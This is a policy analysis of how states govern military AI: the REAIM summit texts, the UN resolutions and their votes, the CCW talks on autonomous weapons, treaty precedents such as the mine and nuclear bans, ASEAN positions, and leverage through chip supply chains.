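The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, in December 2024. *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the "life cycle" of military AI. The draft named an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks, according to a UN summary of the committee vote. ASEAN's defence ministers listed the same three risks in a statement two months later, which suggests the wording had begun to spread.

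The table shows the record up to the latest committee vote. UN votes appear as the numbers in favour, against and abstaining.

| Text | Where and when | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 endorsements | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action | Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 endorsements | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
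| Pathways to Action | A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 endorsements at first, later 45, from 85 states attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Resolution 79/239 | First Committee, November 2024 | 165–2–6 | In favour | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Resolution 80/58 | First Committee, November 2025 | 163–5–5 | Against | Did not oppose |
| Resolution 80/58 | Full Assembly, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Did not oppose or abstain |
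| Third resolution | First Committee, October 2026 | 171 in favour | – | – |

The 2025 committee figure comes from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The Assembly figure comes from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

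### A Coruña and the missing recommendations

Spain had planned to host the third summit in the second half of 2025 but held it in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. RSIS thinks that the delay reduced momentum, and that Washington's relations had worsened in the meantime with both Beijing and Europe, where Donald Trump's interest in annexing Greenland had caused alarm.

The list of endorsements has grown since the summit. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsing states, about half of those that attended and less than a quarter of the UN's members. Nearly a third of UN members had endorsed the Seoul text. About two thirds of the 45 are European. The Philippines and Singapore are the only ASEAN members on the list, although no ASEAN member voted against resolution 80/58 or abstained on it in the full General Assembly.

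American disapproval does not seem to fully explain the low number. Poland and the three Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection, did not endorse the text, but Japan, South Korea and the Philippines rely on it too, and all three did. Part of the gap between the summit and the UN probably comes from procedure. At the UN a government has to take a position or visibly avoid one, while at a summit it can attend without saying anything.

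The states at A Coruña agreed to a text that falls short of what the summit's own experts wanted. The Global Commission's September 2025 report made five core recommendations, and by RSIS's comparison, the states kept two. They agreed to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility from design to use. Each government can carry these out alone and decide for itself whether it has done enough.

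The three recommendations they left out would have required governments to commit to something together:

- a legally binding agreement that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons
- a permanent forum for dialogue on military AI
- a central network of experts to share knowledge and train officials

RSIS did not find the omissions surprising. Nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals, and most governments are wary of paying for new institutions. All three ideas have come up at the UN, either before or since, with different results.

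### The vote on nuclear command

The General Assembly had taken up the nuclear idea two months before the A Coruña summit. In resolution 80/23, it demanded that humans keep "control and oversight" of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, until the weapons are eliminated. The resolution is not legally binding, unlike the measure the commission proposed. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command, such as false or corrupted data leading to a hasty launch.

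The full Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The committee had approved it a month earlier by 115 votes to 8, also with 44 abstentions.

This seems inconsistent with the Lima statement Biden and Xi had made a year earlier, and with similar promises by Britain and France. One explanation is that those promises covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution also covers the communications that carry warnings and orders, where armed forces may well want to use AI. The other is that nuclear powers will accept a restriction they have worded themselves but resist one that other states demand. Both reasons probably applied, but the vote cannot show which mattered more.

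Britain, France and Pakistan later endorsed the A Coruña text, which omits the nuclear commitment. The omission made the text acceptable to these three nuclear powers, but not to the United States or China, the two most important to the military AI race.

### Why the United States changed its vote

The United States voted for the Dutch and South Korean resolution in November 2024, near the end of Biden's presidency, and against a follow-up resolution a year later. In its *Explanation of vote*, the Trump administration promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegation argued that the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with control over the country's "warfighters". It called the United States the "gold standard" for the use of AI and said it would welcome talks with other nations outside the UN.

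The sponsors' main addition in 2025 was three days of informal talks in Geneva, which would fall far short of control over American forces. According to estimates read out to the committee, the talks would cost the UN less than $80,000.

The American worry about where the process might lead is more reasonable. The Dutch delegate told the committee that the sponsors wanted a "gradual step by step approach" and did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts. The sponsors meant this to reassure governments that were not ready to move quickly, but a government that wants no international rules on AI has good reason to oppose even a small first step.

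Later US actions make the offer to talk outside the UN less convincing. Three months later, the United States did not endorse the A Coruña text from REAIM, which is outside the UN. The following week it also voted against creating a UN panel of 40 scientists on the risks and effects of AI, and only Paraguay voted with it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

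The administration did, however, agree to a regular AI dialogue with Beijing in September 2026. China got this dialogue because it has advanced AI and forces that could clash with American ones. Being American allies seems to have helped the Netherlands and South Korea much less, since neither could keep Washington's support for a text that demanded almost nothing.

### What other opponents object to

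Russia has voted against the resolutions from the start. Its delegate told the First Committee in 2025 that the resolutions promote an "exclusively Western approach" and objected to the attention they give to the REAIM summits, which Russia considers exclusive. Russia holds that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, contains no concept of "responsible use". It also thinks the sponsors exaggerate the dangers of military AI, arguing that AI can reduce errors in weapons.

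Iran and Belarus abstained. Iran's delegate called it premature to say that existing law fully applies to AI, and worried that states with advanced AI would use "responsible application" as a reason to deny the technology to others. The Belarusian delegate complained that the draft does not define its main terms or distinguish between kinds of weapon.

Some of these criticisms are self-serving, but the one about definitions is fair. If states never settle what "responsible" means, an army can adopt the word without changing anything. The sponsors probably gain votes from the vagueness. Russia criticised the paragraph about international law for including human rights law, and twelve states abstained when the committee voted on that paragraph separately, compared with five on the resolution as a whole.

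### Geneva and the structured dialogue

The talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States stayed away. Its absence was awkward because one of the main examples was its own use of Maven against Iran. Governments and experts could discuss how AI speeds up targeting and leaves less time for human judgement, but they could not question the state with the most recent experience of it.

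Proposals at the meeting ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, to exchanges of information. The participants did not agree on any of them, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding, but most thought more talks would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to use the summer to think about what the General Assembly should do next.

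The First Committee passed a third resolution on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. This revives the commission's idea of a forum for dialogue, which the states at A Coruña had left out eight months earlier. The term suggests something more regular than a single three-day exchange, but not necessarily negotiations. The United States said it objected to the 2025 text because talks could grow into governance, an objection that would apply at least as strongly to the new resolution.

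The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in the summer of 2026, the UN's first permanent platform on those subjects. In October the institute announced a new forum on military AI within the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The institute's head, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do but said it would bring together people from every relevant sector.

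Geiss also said that all five major nuclear powers (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) had given the centre money. China and the United States therefore helped pay for a UN centre on AI and security, although neither had endorsed the latest REAIM text. They seem to accept research and discussion even when they will not make a joint commitment.

A second project at the centre may have more practical effect. UNIDIR is writing voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI, and planned consultations with software developers, subcontractors and investors. Geiss argued that companies' design choices determine whether a system is reliable and can operate within the law. Guidelines that reached engineers directly could change weapons without first changing a government's policy. But companies need customers, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a warning to any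 supplier that insists on limits. Guidelines that promote qualities armed forces also want, such as reliability, have a better chance than those that would restrict what customers can do.

### Slow progress or empty agreement

Supporters of this diplomacy can argue that norms take time to develop and can do so without the great powers. In two years, the UN process has moved from a first resolution to a report by the secretary-general, a meeting in Geneva and now a structured dialogue, and it has gained votes even after losing the American one. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a yearbook chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin for the Swedish institute SIPRI, found that international efforts on AI and security increased "in breadth and depth" during 2025. The code for naval encounters is an encouraging precedent because it eventually won over both great powers,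 though that took more than a decade.

The United States endorsed the texts of 2023 and 2024, and a later president could return to them without the Senate's consent. If the Netherlands and South Korea stopped their work on the summits now, they would have to start again if that happened.

The less hopeful reading is that sponsors win large majorities mostly by asking for little, and that support falls as commitments become more binding. In 2026, 171 states voted for more dialogue, but only 45 have endorsed the principles from A Coruña. No nuclear-armed state voted for the demand for human control of nuclear command. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that talks on autonomous weapons ended in November without settling the question of legal force, after American and Russian opposition.

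This explains the UN votes well, but not why endorsements fell between Seoul and A Coruña, even though the states at A Coruña left out the most demanding recommendations. The loss of both great powers may have made the text seem less worth endorsing, or governments may have seen little point in a third set of principles before they had carried out the first two. If the great powers' absence caused the fall, smaller states are partly following them, which is a problem for a strategy that depends on smaller states going first.

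The summit texts and UN resolutions have given ministries outside the race a common vocabulary, and some of those ministries will write it into their own rules. There is little sign so far that this puts pressure on Washington or Beijing. The structured dialogue will be a better test than another vote. The norm will have reached national policy if supporters use the dialogue to publish their rules on military AI and question one another about them, but not if they only repeat their positions, as Russia says a limited number of states did at UN consultations in New York in May 2025.

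### Effects on American and Chinese policy

The United States responded most clearly to REAIM at the first summit, where it launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states later endorsed it. The summit deserves some credit for the declaration because it gave American officials a deadline and an audience, but the content drew on existing American policy. The Pentagon had issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and its ethical principles for AI in 2020. The United States was using a middle-power summit to spread its own norms, and influence ran mainly from Washington to the other participants.

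Since 2025, American policy has moved away from the summit texts and UN resolutions. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, published a month before the A Coruña summit, put speed ahead of testing. Neither the summit's text nor the resolutions have visibly slowed its implementation.

The summits' influence on China is harder to judge. In 2021, before REAIM existed, China told other states that military AI should remain under human control, so endorsing the Call to Action in 2023 required little change in its position. It declined to endorse the Seoul text in September 2024, but accepted the nuclear statement with Biden two months later. The summits may have helped make the subject familiar, but the timing suggests that Beijing preferred to make its promise directly to Washington. The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 fits this pattern, since neither government had endorsed the latest REAIM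 text.

China promotes a UN resolution of its own, on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. The full General Assembly had passed it again by 4 December 2026, according to CGTN's Korean-language report *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded by criticising countries that build barriers around science and technology. Beijing therefore has a reason to be on good terms with the UN majority that is unrelated to restraining its own armed forces, because it wants allies against American export controls.

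The summits and resolutions at first won endorsements from both great powers, which ASEAN's statement on military AI never has, but they have since lost that support. No change in what either country builds or how it operates can be traced to them. Another document is unlikely to reverse this. RSIS suggests that any fourth summit should work out how to put limits into practice rather than produce another outcome document, but the A Coruña meeting ended without a decision to hold another summit. Singapore would be a sensible host because it helped to run the Seoul summit, endorsed the A Coruña text and chairs ASEAN's defence meetings in 2027. It is also well placed to ask the other ASEAN members why they accept these ideas at the UN but, apart from the Philippines, have not endorsed them at a summit.

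## Treaties made with or without the great powers

None of the summit texts or UN resolutions on military AI is binding. Governments that want binding rules can negotiate them in a forum where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. An agreement there could cover all three, but each can block any provision it dislikes. Willing states can instead write a stricter treaty among themselves and hope that it changes how other states behave. Diplomats have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in a forum with vetoes since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years.

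### Talks in which every state has a veto

The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. The parties add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

The United States, China and Russia have all joined a CCW protocol that bans blinding lasers. Sweden began pressing for the ban in the 1980s, and the parties adopted it in 1995. It covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but lets armies use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser at about the time the ban was adopted, so a middle power's proposal probably helped to change what a great power built, which is the hardest of the four tests. But few commanders thought that blinding lasers would decide a war, and every army feared that its own soldiers would be blinded.

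Autonomous weapons have been much harder to regulate by treaty. An expert group spent years on a "rolling text" of possible rules. Its May 2025 working definition was broad enough that it might cover some missile defences already in use. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls the expert group's September report heavily watered down and blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text again in November.

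The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, so delegates worked informally all week, as Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Løvold's account shows how the proposed mandate shrank:

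| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
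| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The experts will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the deal a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The agreement to draft something is some progress, but any of the 128 states can still block a binding version. The mandate will also end before the next American president takes office in January 2029, so the pro-treaty states will face the same American objection unless the Trump administration changes its mind.

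### What the two sides disagree about

The United States favours voluntary norms. Russia argues that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Russia is partly right, because that law forbids attacks on civilians whatever weapon an army uses. The majority at the conference replied that the law's drafters did not have automated targeting in mind. For example, a commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, but no specific rule states how well the commander must be able to predict what a machine will attack.

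Most supporters of a treaty want to answer that with two sets of rules. The first would ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and many supporters would also ban weapons that target people. The second would regulate the rest, perhaps by limiting how long a weapon may search, over what area and for which targets. These are the "prohibitions and restrictions" that disappeared from the final text.

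India and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026), a report in the Austrian newspaper Heute. The report does not list China, which has said since 2018 that it would support banning the use of fully autonomous weapons. But China defines them so narrowly that few planned weapons would count. For example, the weapon must be impossible to stop once it starts. China may also have been content to let Washington and Moscow take the blame. Even if the United States and China agreed on a rule, Russia could veto its adoption by the CCW.

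### Support in the General Assembly

Austria has led a parallel effort at the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The table gives the votes on its yearly resolution.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | – |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | – |
| 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining |
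| 2026 | 163 for | – |

The 2026 figure comes from *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a report by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty. A United Nations summary of the 2023 vote shows that the United States supported the first resolution, Russia and India opposed it, and China abstained.

Support for the resolutions has hardly changed in three years, and they require little. The 2025 text called on the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation" but did not order another round of UN talks. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticised that choice. The number of states ready to go further has grown faster. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 by August 2026, and the campaign counted 98 at the Review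 Conference that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The last group is defined more broadly than the other two, so the real growth was smaller than these figures suggest. The campaign's most quoted figure, 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, includes any country that has ever expressed support for one.

The Assembly could also adopt a treaty itself if the CCW cannot reach consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a vote a few days later. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States signed it, but Trump renounced the signature in 2019. If the experts complete a good text on autonomous weapons by 2028, supporters could take it to the Assembly too. This would combine the two routes,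 because the great powers would have helped to draft the treaty but could not stop others from adopting it. The risk is that Russia and the United States know this could happen, and so have a reason to keep the text weak.

### Where ASEAN's members stand

According to Liu (2025), in *Southeast Asia Can’t Afford to Sit Out the “Killer Robots” Debate*, only four ASEAN members were parties to the CCW in December 2025: Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore. The others can observe but have no say in decisions, so Indonesia and Malaysia had no veto over a text that might one day cover weapons they want to buy. Liu notes that a broad definition could include loitering munitions (drones that circle before diving at a target), in which both countries have shown interest, as well as the guns on Vietnamese frigates that automatically shoot down incoming missiles.

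The Philippines has been the most active. Enrique Manalo, then its foreign secretary, told a regional meeting in Manila that the country and fourteen others had proposed a CCW protocol outlawing fully autonomous weapons (*Opening remarks of Hon Enrique A Manalo*). The Philippines holds that states should never develop weapons that lack meaningful human control or cannot comply with international law, and that they should regulate other weapons with autonomous functions (Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs, *Costa Rica regional conference on the social and humanitarian impact*). In the First Committee in 2025, it again called for a universal, binding instrument and co-sponsored Austria's resolution. A Filipino diplomat has also helped the expert group's chair find compromises.

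The Philippines has been more cautious about when to negotiate. It did not join the 42 states in September 2025, perhaps because its delegates lacked time to consult Manila. It was also not among the seven states that proposed negotiations in November 2026. Thailand joined the 42, although it had only observer status. Liu connects this with Thailand's border war with Cambodia that summer, in which armed drones caused damage.

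Singapore joined the CCW in 2023 and, with Australia, Britain and Canada, backed a different statement on considering the next steps. Its practical examples impressed other delegations. Its policy, published in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Disarmament*, is to promote "responsible governance" of these weapons, which leaves the question of a treaty open.

ASEAN's foreign ministers have gone a little further than its defence ministers. In July 2024 they expressed concern about autonomous weapons specifically, including the risk that they would spread, according to The Jakarta Post's *Southeast Asia expresses concern over arms race in region* (2024). An ASEAN Regional Forum meeting on disarmament also discussed them in April 2026. Kmentt, the speaker from Austria, told the meeting that the CCW lacked members "in particular in your region" (*Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, 2026).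 He argued that cheap autonomous weapons would spread easily, so states that do not make them will still be affected by them.

The other seven could easily gain a vote before 2028 by joining the CCW, though many would need to pass legislation first. Joining would make it harder for the great powers to treat this as a European and Latin American cause, but other members would keep their vetoes.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

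Canada started the best-known treaty made without the great powers. In May 1996, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. In October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a ban on antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Negotiators in Oslo could decide by a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block the text. The United States wanted an exception for Korea, did not get it, and stayed out. China and Russia also stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

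Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. It launched its process after states in the CCW failed to agree in November 2006 to negotiate a ban. More than 100 states adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008, again without the United States, China or Russia.

US conduct is the best evidence that these treaties influenced states that did not join them. US forces have hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991. The United States stopped making them in 1997 and promised in 2014 not to use them outside Korea. In June 2008, weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon ordered its forces to give up the least reliable cluster munitions by the end of 2018. In 2016 the United States stopped supplying cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia, and Textron, the last American manufacturer, ended production, citing falling orders and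 the political climate.

The treaties do not fully explain these changes. Congress had banned exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the Ottawa treaty, and American forces fought few wars after 1991 in which mines would have been useful. But the timing of the 2008 order suggests that the new treaty influenced declared policy. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and only about a dozen still do or keep the option. A few of those that stopped, including Egypt and Israel, never joined the Ottawa treaty. The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the landmine treaty changed what non-members considered acceptable.

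The restraint lasted only while it required little sacrifice. The Pentagon abandoned the 2018 deadline in 2017. The United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved antipersonnel mines for it in 2024. In December 2025, Hegseth reportedly ordered an end to the limits on mines. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. In Southeast Asia, Myanmar's army never stopped using mines, and the country had more recorded mine casualties than any other in 2023 and 2024.

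Recorded casualties worldwide from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose above 6,000 in 2024. Members of the mine ban treaty destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Most of the benefit thus came from the members' own actions, regardless of what the United States or China decided.

Some members have now left these treaties. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which belongs to neither treaty. In terms of the earlier game, they had held back while their rival raced, and they no longer wanted to forgo a weapon that Russia was using nearby. Ukraine said in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty.

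The Philippines could face the same problem. It is ASEAN's strongest supporter of an autonomous weapons treaty and the member with the most frequent confrontations with China. If Chinese autonomous vessels began pushing Philippine ships away from disputed reefs, a future government might regret giving up similar vessels.

Both treaties also have Southeast Asian members. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) reports that Laos, which American aircraft covered with cluster munitions during the Vietnam War, hosted a meeting on these weapons in autumn 2026. Thailand and Cambodia both belong to the landmine treaty, but in 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their border. Cambodia denied it, and both governments treated laying mines as an offence.

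### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, is the most ambitious example but has so far had the least effect on the great powers. Its members may not make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states joined the negotiations or the treaty, and all nine are modernising their arsenals.

Southeast Asia has been one of the strongest supporters of the nuclear weapons ban treaty. According to Caballero-Anthony and Trajano (2022), most of the region's governments have backed the ban since other states first proposed it. Singapore is the only ASEAN member that has not signed. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Singapore* reports that the country already complies with every prohibition and could join without changing its conduct. It therefore seems to have stayed out because it doubts the treaty rather than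 because it wants nuclear weapons.

In 2025, the nuclear ban drew far more opposition at the UN than the landmine treaty did. In the full General Assembly, 159 states supported the resolution on the landmine treaty and one opposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will. The nuclear ban had 119 supporters and 45 opponents, including many American allies that rely on US nuclear weapons for protection. A ban puts less pressure on a great power whose allies also defend the weapon. The same could happen with military AI if American allies come to depend on American targeting systems.

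### Ireland's proposal to stop the spread of nuclear weapons

Ireland had much more success with a proposal that the great powers wanted for their own reasons. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the General Assembly to recognise the danger of more countries getting nuclear weapons. The key paragraph won 37 votes, but 44 states abstained and Aiken withdrew the draft. He returned with new versions each year. The Soviet bloc abstained in 1959 and the United States in 1960, partly because they disagreed about American nuclear weapons in Europe.

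In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution, calling on nuclear states not to give others control of nuclear weapons and on all other states not to make or acquire them. The United States could accept this because it kept control of its weapons in Europe. These requests became commitments in the first two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, was the first to sign it.

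Ireland proposed the idea behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and promoted it for three years, but the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text. Both feared a world with many nuclear powers, and both especially wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. The treaty's main restriction fell on states without nuclear weapons. Those states obtained a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament, but it had no deadline, and many still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept it.

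A similar bargain on military AI might restrict the supply of autonomous weapons to armed groups, or even to smaller states. The United States and China might both like that, but Southeast Asian governments would have less reason to, because they would be accepting limits on what they could buy while the two largest programmes continued. Any ASEAN member that copied Aiken would need to demand a firmer promise in return than the one made in 1968.

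### Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone

ASEAN has itself sought promises from great powers by treaty. Ten Southeast Asian states signed the Treaty of Bangkok on 15 December 1995, and it came into force in March 1997. They promised not to develop, acquire, control, station, transport or test nuclear weapons anywhere. A commission of foreign ministers oversees the treaty, and its current five-year plan runs to 2027.

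The members can make these promises without anyone's help, and they have kept them. The harder part is a protocol for the five major nuclear powers, the only ones that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN conducts technical review relating to SEANWFZ protocol* lists what each of them would accept:

- to respect the treaty and not help anyone to violate it
- not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any member
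- not to use or threaten to use them anywhere within the zone

For three decades none of the five nuclear powers signed the protocol, although all five have joined the equivalent one for Latin America. ASEAN's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* gives the main reasons. The zone includes members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which can extend 200 nautical miles or more from the coast and whose boundaries in the South China Sea are disputed. The nuclear powers also worried about the passage of nuclear-powered ships. The protocol would also stop them from firing nuclear weapons from inside the zone at targets outside it. For example, an American submarine in the South China Sea could not launch a nuclear missile at China.

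The two sides planned a signing ceremony for July 2012, but ASEAN postponed it after Britain, France and Russia submitted reservations that would have weakened their promises. ASEAN then insisted for years that all five sign together without reservations, which let the most reluctant state hold up the others. In July 2023, ASEAN's foreign ministers agreed to explore letting willing states sign individually if each first gave written assurance that it would make no reservations.

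The change produced some movement. Ministers meeting in Kuala Lumpur in July 2025 reaffirmed the zone, and Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, said that China and Russia were willing to sign the protocol, according to Xinhua's *ASEAN reaffirms commitment to keep SE Asia nuclear-weapon-free* (2025). The United States was still reviewing it. At the start of 2026 these positions had not changed, and none of the three had signed.

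China would give up little by signing, because it has said since 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first. Signing would also please ASEAN and put pressure on Washington. The United States would give up more, since it keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first and its submarines operate across the region. China's willingness is therefore better evidence of its interests than of ASEAN's influence. Still, ASEAN wrote the text that China says it will accept, and a signature would turn a general Chinese policy into a legal promise to its neighbours.

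A regional treaty on autonomous weapons could follow this model. Stop Killer Robots (2021) proposed one for Southeast Asia that would allow for governments' different interests. ASEAN's members could ban such weapons from their own forces and territory, then invite outside powers to sign a protocol. If the zone covered the South China Sea, the same objections would return. The United States would defend freedom of navigation for its uncrewed ships, and China would dispute whose waters they were in. A zone limited to land, ports and undisputed territorial waters would be easier to agree on, and it would still affect any great power that wanted to base or test these weapons in a member state.

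### Which parts of military AI a treaty could cover

States could not ban military AI by treaty as they banned antipersonnel mines in 1997. One reason is that the same image-recognition model can sort medical supplies or find a tank. Breaches would also be hard to detect, whereas a deminer can dig up a mine and identify who made it. And armed forces believe AI may decide their next war, while many officers at the time of the mine ban thought they could manage without the mines.

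Supporters of a treaty have a reasonable answer to the first of these objections. The laser protocol bans one use of a general technology without restricting the others. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly covers toxic chemicals according to their purpose and permits them for industry and medicine. A treaty can target a use if its drafters can describe that use precisely, and some parts of military AI are much easier to describe than others.

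| | Autonomous weapons that target people | AI that advises commanders | A human decision on nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rule define it clearly? | Fairly well | Poorly | Well |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Sometimes, from wreckage or patterns of attack | Rarely | Probably not |
| What would armed forces give up? | Some advantage, especially when jamming cuts links to pilots | A great deal | Little, by their own account |

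Autonomous weapons that target people are the best candidate for a treaty among willing states. Such a treaty could build a stigma against these weapons, stop members from producing or selling them, and make it harder for a great power to use members' bases for them. Campaigners would need evidence of the weapons' victims, as they had with mines, but this is difficult to get when a drone's wreckage does not show whether a person chose the target. The best time to persuade states is before they own many such weapons, and the war in Ukraine is shortening that time.

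None of the treaty precedents fits AI that advises commanders. A system like Maven leaves the final decision to a person, so it would fall outside most proposed definitions of autonomous weapons, including the CCW's. Standards for testing and training, or the confidence-building measures that need no treaty, are more realistic for these systems.

Human control over the use of nuclear weapons resembles the Irish case. The United States and China accepted the principle in Lima in 2024, and neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. A small state could propose a short treaty text that repeats their Lima wording and leaves out the wider demands of the Assembly's 2025 resolution on nuclear command. ASEAN could invite each of the five nuclear powers to make the same promise when it signs the protocol to the Treaty of Bangkok. It should keep the invitation separate from the protocol, because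 a new condition would give them another reason to delay signing.

States that want a ban on autonomous weapons have to decide how long to wait for consensus in the CCW. Løvold expects those that are serious to pursue a ban outside it. Rauf thinks a separate process depends on what the next two years produce and on whether supporters have the will to leave. Supporters could prepare for either route by drafting a complete treaty now, using it to argue for stronger wording at the CCW talks in Geneva, and setting a date in 2028 after which they would take it elsewhere. The landmine ban treaty was ready to sign only fourteen months after Canada stopped waiting for consensus.

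## Leverage through chips, minerals, bases and arms purchases

American and Chinese military AI depends on other countries. The chips it runs on require Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory. Drones and aircraft often need foreign airfields, and their makers want foreign customers. Other governments could withhold supplies, airfield access or purchases, or attach conditions to them. The Netherlands and Malaysia have both restricted chip technology under American pressure, and these restrictions have mostly hurt China. No government has publicly made its supplies to either great power conditional on restraint in military AI.

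### What smaller states supply

The shares below are approximate and date from 2024 or 2025, except those for ASML's sales and Malaysia's data centres, which are from 2026.

| Supplier and product | Share of the market | Whom a cut-off would hurt | Main cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, machines that print chips | All of the most advanced | China directly, the United States through the factories that make its chips | A fifth of ASML's sales if China loses access, American parts if the United States does |
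| South Korea, high-bandwidth memory | Four fifths | Mainly the United States | Export earnings and the US alliance |
| Japan, light-sensitive coatings for chips | Nine tenths | Both | Customers who find other suppliers |
| Malaysia, chip packaging and testing | 13% | Both, for some products | Factories that could move elsewhere |
| Malaysia, data centres | 1.4 gigawatts, about half serving China | Mainly China | Half of the business |
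| Indonesia, mined nickel | 60% | Mainly China | Jobs in Chinese-owned smelters |
| Philippines, mined nickel | A tenth | Mainly China | Mining jobs |

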